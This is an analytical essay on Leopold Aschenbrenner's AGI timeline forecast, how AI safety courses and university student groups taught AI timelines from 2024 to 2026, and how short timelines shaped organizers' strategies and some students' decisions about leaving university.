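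Aschenbrenner expected the next gains to come from giving a model the background a new employee picks up in the first month, letting it use a computer as a person does, and letting it think for longer. He measured thinking time in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of work, and a few million would amount to months.

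That is an increase of about 4 OOMs in the compute a model uses while answering. In the board game Hex, a researcher found that 1.2 OOMs more of this compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that ratio, 4 OOMs would replace a little over 3 OOMs of training compute, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Aschenbrenner offers the comparison only as a possibility.

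### Where the counting stops

The total is an estimate of effective compute in 2027. To predict AGI from it, Aschenbrenner has to judge how capable the resulting systems will be, which he does by comparing models to people at different stages of education. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like a PhD or a leading expert. His date for AGI depends on this comparison, which he calls "highly imperfect".

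GPT-4's grade was based mainly on its good writing and exam results. It could beat most high school students on a maths test but couldn't organize a two-week project, which many of them can do. Anyone who graded it on planning would start the second jump much lower and might not expect it to end at expert level. Aschenbrenner relies on unhobbling to close this gap, but he found the gains from unhobbling the hardest to quantify.

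*Summary of Situational Awareness* points out that Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities. He moves from calling AGI by 2027 plausible to writing "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and then says that the error bars are large. Two students could read the chapter carefully and come away with estimates of 15% and 60% without misreading it. His definition of AGI is demanding, though. He means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he complains that other people have started applying the term to very good chatbots.

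### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner chose that definition because he expects companies to put AGI to work on AI research and start an intelligence explosion, as he argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. By his estimate, the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million, soon at ten times human speed or more. He expects this workforce to do a decade of algorithmic research in a year or less. At half an OOM a year, that would add another 5 OOMs on top of AGI.

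Aschenbrenner estimates that a roughly million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because he allows for bottlenecks. He considers compute the most serious one, since 100 million automated researchers would have to run their experiments on the same chips. But he expects them to make fewer mistakes and choose better experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that this alone could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

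Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised a version of the objection that Aschenbrenner found harder to answer. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but a much smaller number of company researchers produce most of the progress on leading models. If academics contribute little because they lack compute, adding millions more researchers without compute shouldn't help much. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on the wrong problems and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods. He may be right, but academics lacked both compute and inside knowledge, so their record can't show which mattered more.

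Another worry is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading company grew at most tenfold. If another hundredfold improvement needs only ten times the effort, and each improvement allows a hundred times as much automated research, progress can sustain itself. But according to the trend he uses, training compute also grew a hundredfold in those four years. If the extra experiments this allowed were responsible for much of the progress, he has overestimated the researchers' contribution, and the supply of chips would hardly grow during a one-year intelligence explosion. His partial answer is that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments.

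*Situational Awareness* also considers incomplete automation. If people still have to do the last 10% of a research project at their old pace, the project can't go more than ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. The essay therefore gives a slower schedule, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, does over 90% of the work and triples the pace in 2027 or 2028, and reaches a tenfold speedup in 2028 or 2029.

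### Why this decade

Aschenbrenner used to doubt short timelines because singling out one decade seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI requires, and that effective compute is growing unusually fast. He expects it to grow by more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade from hardware.

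Much of this growth can't continue. A company that spent $1 million on a model can later spend $1 billion, but Aschenbrenner thinks that after clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, spending will be close to its limit and grow only as fast as the economy. Chip designers have made large gains by specializing their chips for AI, but they will run out of ways to specialize. Algorithmic progress should also slow, because most of the talented people who might work on it will already be doing so. Cotra's model had a similar ceiling on spending.

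Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year from 2023 to 2030 and by a quarter of an OOM a year after that, there is a 58% chance of AGI by 2030, and the median is 2029. If the range is 0 to 20 OOMs instead, the chance by 2030 drops to 35% and the median moves to 2042. In both cases, AGI is four times as likely to arrive in any given year before 2030 as in any given year soon after.

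Someone can accept the whole argument and still have a median AGI date in the 2040s. Aschenbrenner allows for this, and says only that the most likely year should fall around the end of the decade. The argument also implies that a student who reaches 2032 without AGI should expect a much longer wait, rather than just push the date back by a year or two.

### The two BlueDot courses

BlueDot Impact assigned both chapters in its course on the economics of transformative AI. Its July 2025 listing, *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*, advertises a five-day version for economists, with 20 places per course. The listing also mentions a nine-week version that includes four weeks of research and writing.

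In a copy dated 26 February 2026, BlueDot Impact's second unit, *Projected AI progress*, has four core readings and a total reading time of an hour and 20 minutes. Two of the readings are chapters from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The others are "The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" and an item on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. Aschenbrenner's chapters are long, so they take up most of the core reading time unless BlueDot assigned only excerpts.

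The clearest counterargument, "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve", is optional reading. In it, Ramani and Wang argue that the tasks AI finds hardest will limit economic growth, that serious technical obstacles remain, and that social and economic barriers can hold back a technology even when it works. Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' point about hard tasks but says it doesn't apply to his argument, which requires AI to automate only AI research. The two sides are partly answering different questions, but they disagree about what happens after AI research is automated. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics and perhaps push economic growth above 30% a year.

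The optional list has three more items. One describes Davidson's model in which AI speeds up AI research. In another, Karnofsky asks what kind of AI would be transformative and singles out systems that automate science. In the third, "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei is very optimistic about what powerful AI could do for medicine but stresses that slow experiments and human institutions will limit the pace. Participants could also have encountered objections in later units, since a 16 April 2026 copy of BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI* lists units on automation, explosive growth and distribution.

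The course *The Political Economy of AI*, by contrast, presents the sceptics as part of the main debate. Its first week pairs the AI 2027 scenario with an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology, and its second week includes the article by Ramani and Wang.

BlueDot's other course for newcomers was shorter and aimed at a wider audience. Its announcement, *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, offers free online discussions for three hours a day. A copy of the course page, *Intro to Transformative AI*, from 26 April 2025 names the third unit, "The Promise of AI", but lists no readings. A copy of the unit's own page from 16 May 2026 includes *From AGI to Superintelligence* among five core readings, again with an hour and 20 minutes for all of them.

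The unit doesn't include the chapter on counting OOMs. Its participants read that AGI could become superintelligence within a year, but not the calculation that says when AGI might arrive. None of the readings beside it is mainly an argument for long timelines:

- "Machines of Loving Grace", here a core reading.
- "The costs of caution", in which Kelsey Piper argues that delaying AI could also delay benefits that save lives.
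- "Moore's Law for Everything", in which Sam Altman expects AI to create enormous wealth and wants governments to tax companies and land to share it.
- A British government discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, which gives the risks much more space than the others do.

The only optional reading is Karnofsky's. Hopeful texts are an obvious choice for a unit on AI's promise, and other units covered other subjects. But a participant who doubted that superintelligence would follow so quickly would have found objections only in Aschenbrenner's own chapter, where he discusses several. The copies that list the essays date from 2026, so they don't establish what participants read in the courses' first year.

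### Little evidence from student groups

No student group's published syllabus clearly assigns *Situational Awareness*. In summer 2025, AISST's student policy fellowship at Harvard used other material on trends in its opening week, including a 2023 article with four charts on why AI progress was unlikely to slow down. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted Harvard's syllabus that autumn. TAISI, in Toronto, used a near copy of BlueDot's alignment course, which had no week on timelines.

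Two other groups did cover the subject. Brown AI Safety Team opened its autumn 2024 programme with a session on AI's current trajectory. MIT's syllabus, in a copy from 29 May 2026, has a week called *Current Trajectory*, in which students are meant to understand the arguments for acceleration and for slowdown. The further readings include Alexander's essay on biological anchors and a study of how AI tools affected experienced programmers. Either group may have discussed Aschenbrenner. Some of these syllabi are drafts or partial lists, so his absence from them is weak evidence that students weren't reading him.

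His essays reached universities. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab hosted him for a public conversation in September 2024. A class at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, covered the first chapter in November, according to its slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). These were ordinary academic events, and neither shows what AI safety groups were teaching.

### Trends, data and the race with China

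A common objection to the forecast is that straight-line trends often don't last. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that people who expected AI progress to stall have been wrong before. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would get 12.7% on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022. The actual score was about 50%. This is good evidence that experts had underestimated progress on tests, but test questions are short and have known answers, so it is weaker evidence about how many OOMs a system needs before it can run a research project.

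Aschenbrenner thought running out of text was a more serious threat. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and he estimated that a large public collection of web pages held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Under the scaling rule he cited, a model trained with 100 times Llama 3's compute should have about ten times the data, or 150 trillion tokens. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He accepted "a very real chance things stall out".

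Aschenbrenner expected companies to get around the shortage of training data by having models practise on problems, as a student works through a textbook instead of skimming it, and this prediction held up well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits him with anticipating models that reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 later in 2024. It also notes that extra training after the main run drove much of the later progress. AI kept improving despite the data problem, though some of the gains were of a kind that Aschenbrenner had described but not counted in his total.

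In the later chapters, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, that Chinese spies could steal a finished AGI, and that the American government will take over the leading projects by 2027 or 2028. One critic on the EA Forum thought this focus on America could alienate researchers elsewhere, and complained that Aschenbrenner invoked liberty without discussing what superintelligence would do to it. Dubach objected to the comparison with the Manhattan Project because governments could control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it indefinitely.

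Aschenbrenner defends this by arguing that a secure lead gives developers time to work on safety. If China stole a system able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, American developers might feel they had to skip precautions to stay ahead. The danger is real, but telling two governments that the winner will have a decisive military advantage also gives both a reason to hurry. The argument depends heavily on when AGI is expected, because a country that expects it in 2060 has time to negotiate.

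Neither BlueDot unit assigned these chapters. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* recommends essays III to V as three hours of reading on how governments might respond, but describes its recommendations in that part as much less confident.

### The forecast so far

The forecast's deadline is the end of 2027, so as of October 2026 it is too early to say whether it has failed, but its intermediate steps can be checked. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest training cluster in about 2026 would use roughly a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The two figures are very close, although a data centre can do more than train one model.

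"Situational Awareness" also predicted worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that year that four American companies alone planned capital spending of about $725 billion. Not all of it was for AI, but other companies and countries were investing too, so if anything the prediction was probably too low.

The revenue prediction is harder to score. Aschenbrenner thought a large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, based on OpenAI's revenue doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024. At that rate, revenue would be around $75 billion in October 2026 and reach $100 billion at about the end of the year. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion. If the report is right, the trend was more accurate than his mid-2026 estimate.

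The evidence on compute is more mixed. A June 2025 comparison of the forecast with public data showed that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an order of magnitude behind the trend in training compute, while Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about a third of an order of magnitude ahead. Estimates of algorithmic progress roughly matched the forecast but were very uncertain. Dubach, using evidence up to May 2026, judged that most of the technical and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course. He added that anyone who read the industry's specialist newsletters and investor presentations could have worked out most of them.

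The political predictions did much worse. Dubach found no government takeover of the AI companies and no trillions of dollars from Congress, and the United States had loosened its export controls on advanced chips. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on outside audits and internal controls.

Aschenbrenner expected agents that could work independently for weeks by 2027. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that length. If task length doubles every four months, as several organizations estimated, it would reach 160 hours, or one working month, in spring 2027. That matches his schedule, but someone would still need to check the work of an agent that fails half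 its month-long projects.

The most direct test of Aschenbrenner's forecast is whether AI can replace an AI researcher. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to rate the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is fairly close to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, in which AI speeds up engineers but still has blind spots. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after his deadline.

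## What organizers told students, and how they planned for short timelines, 2024 to 2025

*AI Safety University Groups* counted 16 AI safety groups in 2022. By mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner published his forecast, there were around 70. The new organizers had to decide how frankly to talk to newcomers about catastrophe, and whether training people over several years still made sense if AGI might be three years away.

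Thirteen current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online in June 2024 to discuss how to learn from one another. They considered writing a guide together but feared that people would adopt each other's opinions. Instead they asked organizers at 11 universities to write about two pages each on their own group, and seven did. In August, about 15 organizers at the third OASIS workshop voted on 21 claims and then discussed eight of them. People from 13 groups took part in at least one of the three stages.

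| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be "as truthful as possible", "including being ~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Students should do the readings during sessions | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Introductory courses should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 | 5 |
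| It's fine to hold socials jointly with the effective altruism group | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |

Not everyone seems to have voted on every claim, and the half votes presumably came from people who were torn.

The first two results look contradictory. Almost everyone who voted wanted groups to advertise their concern with catastrophe, reversing the 2022 advice to leave "existential risk" out of publicity. But most voted against being as truthful as possible. If exactly 15 people voted, at least two must have taken both positions.

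The second claim combines truthfulness with tone. An organizer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% would have to vote against it to be truthful, because a gloomy advert would misrepresent their view. Another who puts the chance at 60% might vote against it for fear of scaring people off, and would be holding something back. The phrase "as possible" adds to the problem, since a poster can be honest without including its writer's whole view of the future. A vote against the claim doesn't show which of these reasons an organizer had. Many organizers wanted to discuss the claim, but the published takeaways don't mention it. They do mention that organizers saw a lot of room for choosing words, from "existential risks" to "risks from advanced AI".

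Even if the question had been clear, so few votes would be weak evidence about 70 groups. If we round the half votes up, eight out of twelve people rejected the second claim. Had they been a random sample of organizers, the true share against it could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The vote for naming catastrophic risk, nine out of ten, would be stronger evidence of a majority, since the low end of its range is about 56%. But the voters weren't a random sample. They were attending a workshop for AI safety organizers, and the people who wrote up the results had sought out groups they considered among the best in the world.

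The vote on reading has the most support from individual groups. Supporters of reading in sessions doubted that students read properly at home, and argued that people remember a text better when they have just read it. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe sessions at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver where students read silently for an hour over a free dinner, then talked for an hour, and had no homework. At Georgia Tech, students were assigned reading to do at home, and many stopped doing it. The organizers were thinking of moving the readings back into sessions, according to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, an organizer found that most participants did the reading but almost nobody did the exercises.

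### How groups described the risk

The Buenos Aires group had recently started at the city's main university, and its organizers didn't emphasize catastrophic risk much at first. They presented the course as a way to explore AI's risks and its transformative effects on society, and used the readings to introduce the heavier topics. One regular participant, a physics professor, joined to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found that AI safety covered far more than she expected.

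This approach is gentler than mentioning extinction on a poster, and participants were free to leave. But unlike the professor, the organizers knew where the course was going. The story is also about someone who stayed, and a participant who felt misled would probably have stopped coming without explaining why, so the organizers might not have known.

Lucy and Josh founded the UBC group in their final undergraduate year, after meeting other organizers at a workshop in May 2024. They meant to emphasize extreme risks but welcomed people worried about anything from deepfakes to extinction. More than 50 people came to the launch, and most of the members turned out to care mainly about present-day harms, which led to what the founders called a "tug-of-war" over what to discuss. They later focused their programmes on extreme risks, and advised new groups with that focus to start small and expand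 only after establishing it.

The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard was much more direct. Its *Our Mission* mentions catastrophic risk in the first sentence, then says that many experts expect AI as capable as humans in all domains "within the next one or two decades". It cites the billions of dollars going into AI companies and the success of larger training runs. "Many experts" is accurate, but a student reading it wouldn't learn how many experts disagree. The 2023 critique of AI safety outreach had warned about this omission.

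The claim may not have shocked many people at Harvard. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that 40% of students thought extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Around half of those who had taken a class on AI expected it to exceed human abilities at almost all tasks within 30 years. One of the survey's authors belonged to the AI safety group. But 30 years is much longer than one or two decades, and students could agree that extinction risk should be a global priority without being willing to change their degree because of it.

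Students at Georgia Tech could encounter the subject in a milder form, through a university news item that introduces the AI safety group with questions about how language models work, whether AI shares human values, and what happens if people misuse it in war. University staff wrote the item, so it shows how the group looked to outsiders, not necessarily what its organizers told students.

Oxford's student group, OAISI, taught timelines as a subject. Its *Strategy Fellowship* ran for six weeks in autumn 2024, at two hours a week, for newcomers and for people already working on AI safety who wanted to know how timelines affected their work. The planned material on timelines included biological anchors, a four-year-old method that uses brains to estimate how much computation is needed, and the "direct approach", which bases its estimate on how language models improve with scale. Comparing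 the two methods is much more likely to show someone where a date comes from than reading one sentence about what experts believe.

### Keeping a distance from effective altruism

The organizers at OASIS voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that it's fine to share socials with an effective altruism group. The written takeaways are more tentative and list occasional joint events as a possible compromise. The vote isn't strong evidence that organizers wanted to cut ties, since they could want fewer shared socials without wanting to separate entirely.

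People who supported the groups had already concluded that the groups needed a different public image. Covarrubias planned a new support organization and wanted it to have a separate name, logo and website, partly to reach potential organizers with no connection to effective altruism. He thought this might matter less if the new programme set a very high standard for organizers, presumably because fewer of them would then come from outside effective altruism.

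The personal connections to effective altruism lasted longer. The UBC founders got the idea for their group at a workshop run by the Global Challenges Project, which had supplied introductory talks to effective altruism groups in 2022. They looked for teammates in the university's effective altruism club, though students could join the new group without hearing about the movement.

### Field-building with a deadline

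In early 2025 an organizer collected ideas at the next OASIS workshop, held over three days in Berkeley, and turned them into a strategy for groups that expected short timelines. The organizer argued that human AI safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely at the time, because AI systems would then do the research if people still controlled them. Anyone a group trained would therefore have to become useful before then.

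The author cited two forecasters. Cotra, who had by then shortened her timelines, had given a median of 13 years in November 2023, which points to late 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had a median of 2027. The strategy lists his probabilities by year: 19% for 2025, 19% for 2026, 12% for 2027, 6% each for 2028 and 2029, 4% for 2030, and 2% for each year from 2031 to 2035. The remaining 24% is for after 2035 or never.

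The table applies these numbers to people who start training in January 2025. For each full year after they finish training, we calculated the probability that the milestone still hasn't arrived by the end of that year. The last column is the sum of these probabilities.

| Time needed to become useful | Chance of finishing before the milestone | Expected full years of work by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
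| 1 year | 81% | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 62% | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 50% | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 38% | 1.7 |

Under the forecast, a student who needs three years to prepare has about a 50% chance of being ready in time. Finishing a year sooner raises that chance by 12 percentage points, while taking two years longer lowers it by 12, an average of 6 points per extra year. The forecast is therefore a strong reason to hurry students who are nearly ready, but a weaker reason to hurry those who would not be ready by 2027 anyway.

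The odds also change as time passes. The milestone didn't arrive in 2025, so somebody who accepted the same forecast in January 2026 should have given a new three-year student a 54% chance. If it doesn't arrive in 2026 either, the next student's chance will be 61%. A group that closed in 2025 because it was too late would have turned away later students who had better odds under the forecast it relied on.

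All of this assumes that useful human work ends at the milestone. The deadline could be earlier, because AI companies may automate safety research before most other remote jobs. It could also be later, because people might not hand over a job as soon as a machine can do it, and a legislator may still want to hear about AI from a person.

The author wanted groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers, approach professors, run selective training programmes, and prefer small gatherings of capable people to big events. The author suggested that technically skilled students who couldn't contribute to safety research within three years might move into governance, where there was less to learn before reaching the frontier. The author also argued that organizers already doing good research shouldn't give it up to do more organizing, because the most impactful careers to come out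 of these groups had often been those of organizers. This revived the 2022 argument that direct work should come first when time is short.

Political work required more care. Groups could answer official requests for comment on AI policy, which would give students practice and might influence a decision. The author warned that groups funded by Open Philanthropy weren't allowed to lobby, and that activism on mostly left-leaning campuses could make AI safety look partisan. The author suggested considering a protest only in special cases, such as after a severe AI accident or when a respected organization was coordinating one.

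### Graduates, undergraduates and the longer run

One commenter thought the author had exaggerated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter pointed out that people without much experience in AI safety had produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising to a group that wanted big contributions within two years. The author found this encouraging because undergraduates were easier to involve. The organizers at the 2024 workshop had also been very confident that graduate students were hard to attract.

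Based on the table, a graduate student who needs one year of training can expect to do about 1.4 times as much useful work by the end of 2035 as an undergraduate who needs three. If a group can recruit three such undergraduates with the effort it takes to recruit two graduates, it should slightly prefer the undergraduates, assuming they do equally good work once trained. This calculation uses one of the shortest forecasts, and longer timelines would reduce the graduates' advantage.

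In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv reported that Georgia Tech's group received over 160 applications for its introductory course in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. For the next year, they wanted to rely more on people who already had relevant skills, "partially due to timelines". They estimated that a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to learn enough for a job in industry, whereas most graduate students only had to redirect their research. They still wanted many first-years in the introductory course, because first-years are more open to new plans and can help run the group for longer.

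The group's later admissions partly fit the plan. In autumn 2025 its technical course accepted 27 of 54 graduate applicants (50%) and 18 of 67 undergraduates (27%). The following spring, when the course had more room for the people who applied, the rates were almost equal, at 80% and 76%. The graduates may have been better qualified, and the figures don't show how much timelines influenced the organizers.

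Georgia Tech's group also had mixed results with activities that the short timelines strategy favoured. About a dozen members answered two federal requests for information on AI policy, which Yixiong and Parv considered a low-effort way to involve students. They also ran a simulation of AGI's arrival for staff and faculty, adapted from one by the group behind AI 2027. It attracted senior professors, even though they thought the game's conditions were ridiculous. Intensive technical training went worse. By July 2026, only two of about 40 participants were still working with the Georgia Tech group. It dropped the programme because such a demanding curriculum needed more contact with mentors.

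In a reply to Yixiong and Parv, an organizer at the University of Chicago defended spending time on beginners. The Chicago group gave very inexperienced students their first research project, which might help them get a job in AI safety about a year sooner, though the whole process would still take at least three years. The organizer accepted that this was too slow for a scenario like AI 2027, but argued that groups have much more leverage if AGI is five or more years away. The organizer also admitted to being biased, because they thought short timelines were much less likely than most organizers did, and suspected that this was why they kept finding arguments for planning on longer ones.

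Even so, Kokotajlo's forecast supports the argument. A student who needs three years of training would be expected to contribute 2.6 years of work, about 2.4 of which come from cases where the milestone arrives after 2030. Those cases have only a 34% chance, but in most of the others the student finishes training too late or has hardly begun working when the milestone arrives. A year of work in the earlier cases would have to be worth about 17 times as much for them to matter equally. An organizer who cares mainly about what happens if AGI arrives by 2027 should probably not be teaching beginners.

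The short timelines strategy also argued against closing groups. New students arrive every year, AGI may take longer than expected, and finding a successor for a group is much easier than restarting one that has closed. A surviving group could also help with future advocacy and look after its members, so the strategy urged leaders to write down how everything worked and start training replacements early. People were still founding groups in July 2026, when *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* asked readers to suggest possible founders at a long list of American universities, including Michigan State, Howard and Wellesley.

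### Urgency and distress

The strategy predicted that students would become more distressed as AI improved. It said a student who fears that everyone they love may soon die, feels powerless to stop it, and also has exams is likely to burn out, especially if the people around them don't understand. It suggested that emotional support might become a group's most important function, and recommended that leaders take visible breaks, talk about how they cope, make time for personal conversations in meetings, and hold social events unrelated to AI.

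This advice is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with the rest of the strategy. A group that admits only the most promising applicants and prefers small gatherings will have few places for a frightened first-year with no research skills, so it may turn away the students who most need company. Groups could avoid this by selecting only for research programmes and opening socials to everyone.

The author gave no figures on distress, and most students at one group appear not to have felt much urgency. Josh, one of the UBC founders, believed AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Because students often give their career plans little thought, he had hoped strong arguments would lead many of them to change those plans. Participants in the technical introduction rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks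 from AI. The average rating was 3.41 in the first session (22 responses) and 3.69 in the last (16 responses). The median was 3.5 both times.

The average may have risen without anyone changing their mind. If the six people missing from the second survey had averaged about 2.7 in the first, their absence alone would explain the rise. The survey was anonymous, so the organizers couldn't check. They knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety, and guessed that the group was part of the reason some of them had chosen that work.

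Josh thought that AI safety careers might not feel attainable in a city with few jobs in the field, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. Some also had money worries or family expectations. Other participants may have understood him but disagreed about the risk.

### Students who thought about leaving university

Short timelines have led a few students to question whether to finish their degrees. The Chicago organizer thought that the students most serious about having an impact before an early AGI tended to drop out, and knew of three at that university who had. This secondhand report from one campus is the closest thing to a count, and the organizer didn't describe what the three did next. It also can't show how common dropping out is, because nobody knows how many of their fellow students had the same timelines and stayed.

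Individual accounts are easier to find, and the motives in them differ. *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* describes a computer science student, due to graduate in 2028, who was mainly worried about getting a job. The student feared that graduates would face extreme competition even from existing AI, and was considering dropping out or at least changing subject. They cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of AGI before 2028.

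The narrator of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, by contrast, decides to leave Stanford and devote themselves to preventing a catastrophe because they are convinced that very little time is left. The essay is about burnout, has a deliberately provocative title, and tells the story dramatically, so it is better evidence that its author expected readers to recognize this kind of person than that a particular student left Stanford.

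The most detailed account is by a student organizer in Atlanta who had finished one year of university and in 2026 was still deciding whether to drop out. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, the student estimates putting about 65% of a full effort into classes in the first semester and 40% in the second, as AI safety work took over. If they stayed, they expected to take perhaps one class the next semester. Short timelines were one of their main reasons to leave, along with the quality of the teaching and the time classes took. Their main reasons to stay included their immaturity and existing responsibilities.

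The student called their belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to think much harder about it before deciding. They felt torn between acting immediately and learning enough to know what they were trying to achieve. A commenter who didn't believe in short timelines suggested an easier degree, which would give the student more free time and some insurance if AI took longer to transform the economy.

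Others have debated dropping out more generally. In the comments on *Dropping out isn't a plan*, one person defended leaving without a detailed plan, because a student may first need to leave university before they can think properly about what to do with their life. Another supported leaving for a job at an alignment organization and thought programmers could safely quit because they could easily find work again, but worried more about students who weren't yet good enough to be hired. Someone replying in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* strongly discouraged almost anyone who wanted an impactful career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. They suspected that degrees might become more valuable as signals, because employers will find it harder to compare applicants using work tests once AI can help everyone do well on them.

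Kokotajlo's numbers give a rough idea of what a student could gain by leaving university early. If leaving in January 2025 let them finish training in two years instead of three, their chance of being ready in time would rise from 50% to 62%, and they could expect about half a year more useful work by the end of 2035. But there is a 34% chance that the milestone comes after 2030, which would leave them looking for jobs for years without a degree. A student with an offer from a good research team might reasonably take that risk, but one who would spend the first year at home working through online courses could easily gain nothing.

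## What courses assign on timelines in 2026

In 2021, participants in the Cambridge course began with one forecast of when AGI might arrive. By early 2026, BlueDot Impact was giving newcomers several texts with different views on the question. Its main starting course, AGI Strategy, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call. BlueDot Impact wants experts from other fields, people already heading for jobs in AI safety, and newcomers who are serious about making "big moves".

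The second unit, on what drives AI progress, covers timelines. In a copy from February 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Will AI progress accelerate even faster?* lists 50 minutes of core reading, most of it about why people disagree. In a copy from April, BlueDot Impact's *Intelligence Explosion* lists 70 minutes, most of it by people who expect rapid progress. One session more likely replaced the other than ran alongside it, because the essay "Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology" is core in the February copy and optional in the April one, which would be odd within a single version of the course.

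### The core essays in the April copy

The first core reading is *The most important time in history is now*, by the popular science blogger Pueyo (2025). Much like Aschenbrenner, he describes AI rising from the level of a high school student to that of a PhD in two years. He draws on prediction markets, researchers' opinions and benchmarks, then asks whether data, computing power or electricity could stop the rise. He wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. He concludes that such efficiency gains point to an approaching intelligence explosion.

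R1 is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks. According to the estimates Aschenbrenner used, the computation needed for a given result was already falling about threefold a year, so one model that needed surprisingly little may only show that the decline was continuing. An explosion would require the decline to speed up. Reducing the computation needed for training also helps more with a shortage of chips or electricity than with a shortage of data.

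"The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" is much older. The blogger Tim Urban wrote it in 2015 for readers who had never thought about the subject. He argues that people underestimate future change because they extend the recent past in a straight line, and that an AI able to improve itself could quickly go from human level to far beyond it. He cites a survey in which researchers' median estimate for AGI was 2040. The essay predates modern language models, so it can introduce the idea of an intelligence explosion but offers little evidence about how close one is.

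The third essay, Toner's *“Long” Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, is the most useful for someone who distrusts forecasts. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes how the debate over timelines has changed. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparing was a waste of time. To show how bold the first view was, Toner cites a 2016 post containing an 8,500-word defense of a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

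Many of today's sceptics give dates for AGI that would once have counted as short timelines. If the old argument for preparing was sound, it applies to their dates too. A student can accept this without deciding who is right about 2027.

A reader on the EA Forum replied that long timelines had become short only among the people Toner knows in tech circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists two months earlier whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that tech people might not realize how hard the physics is.

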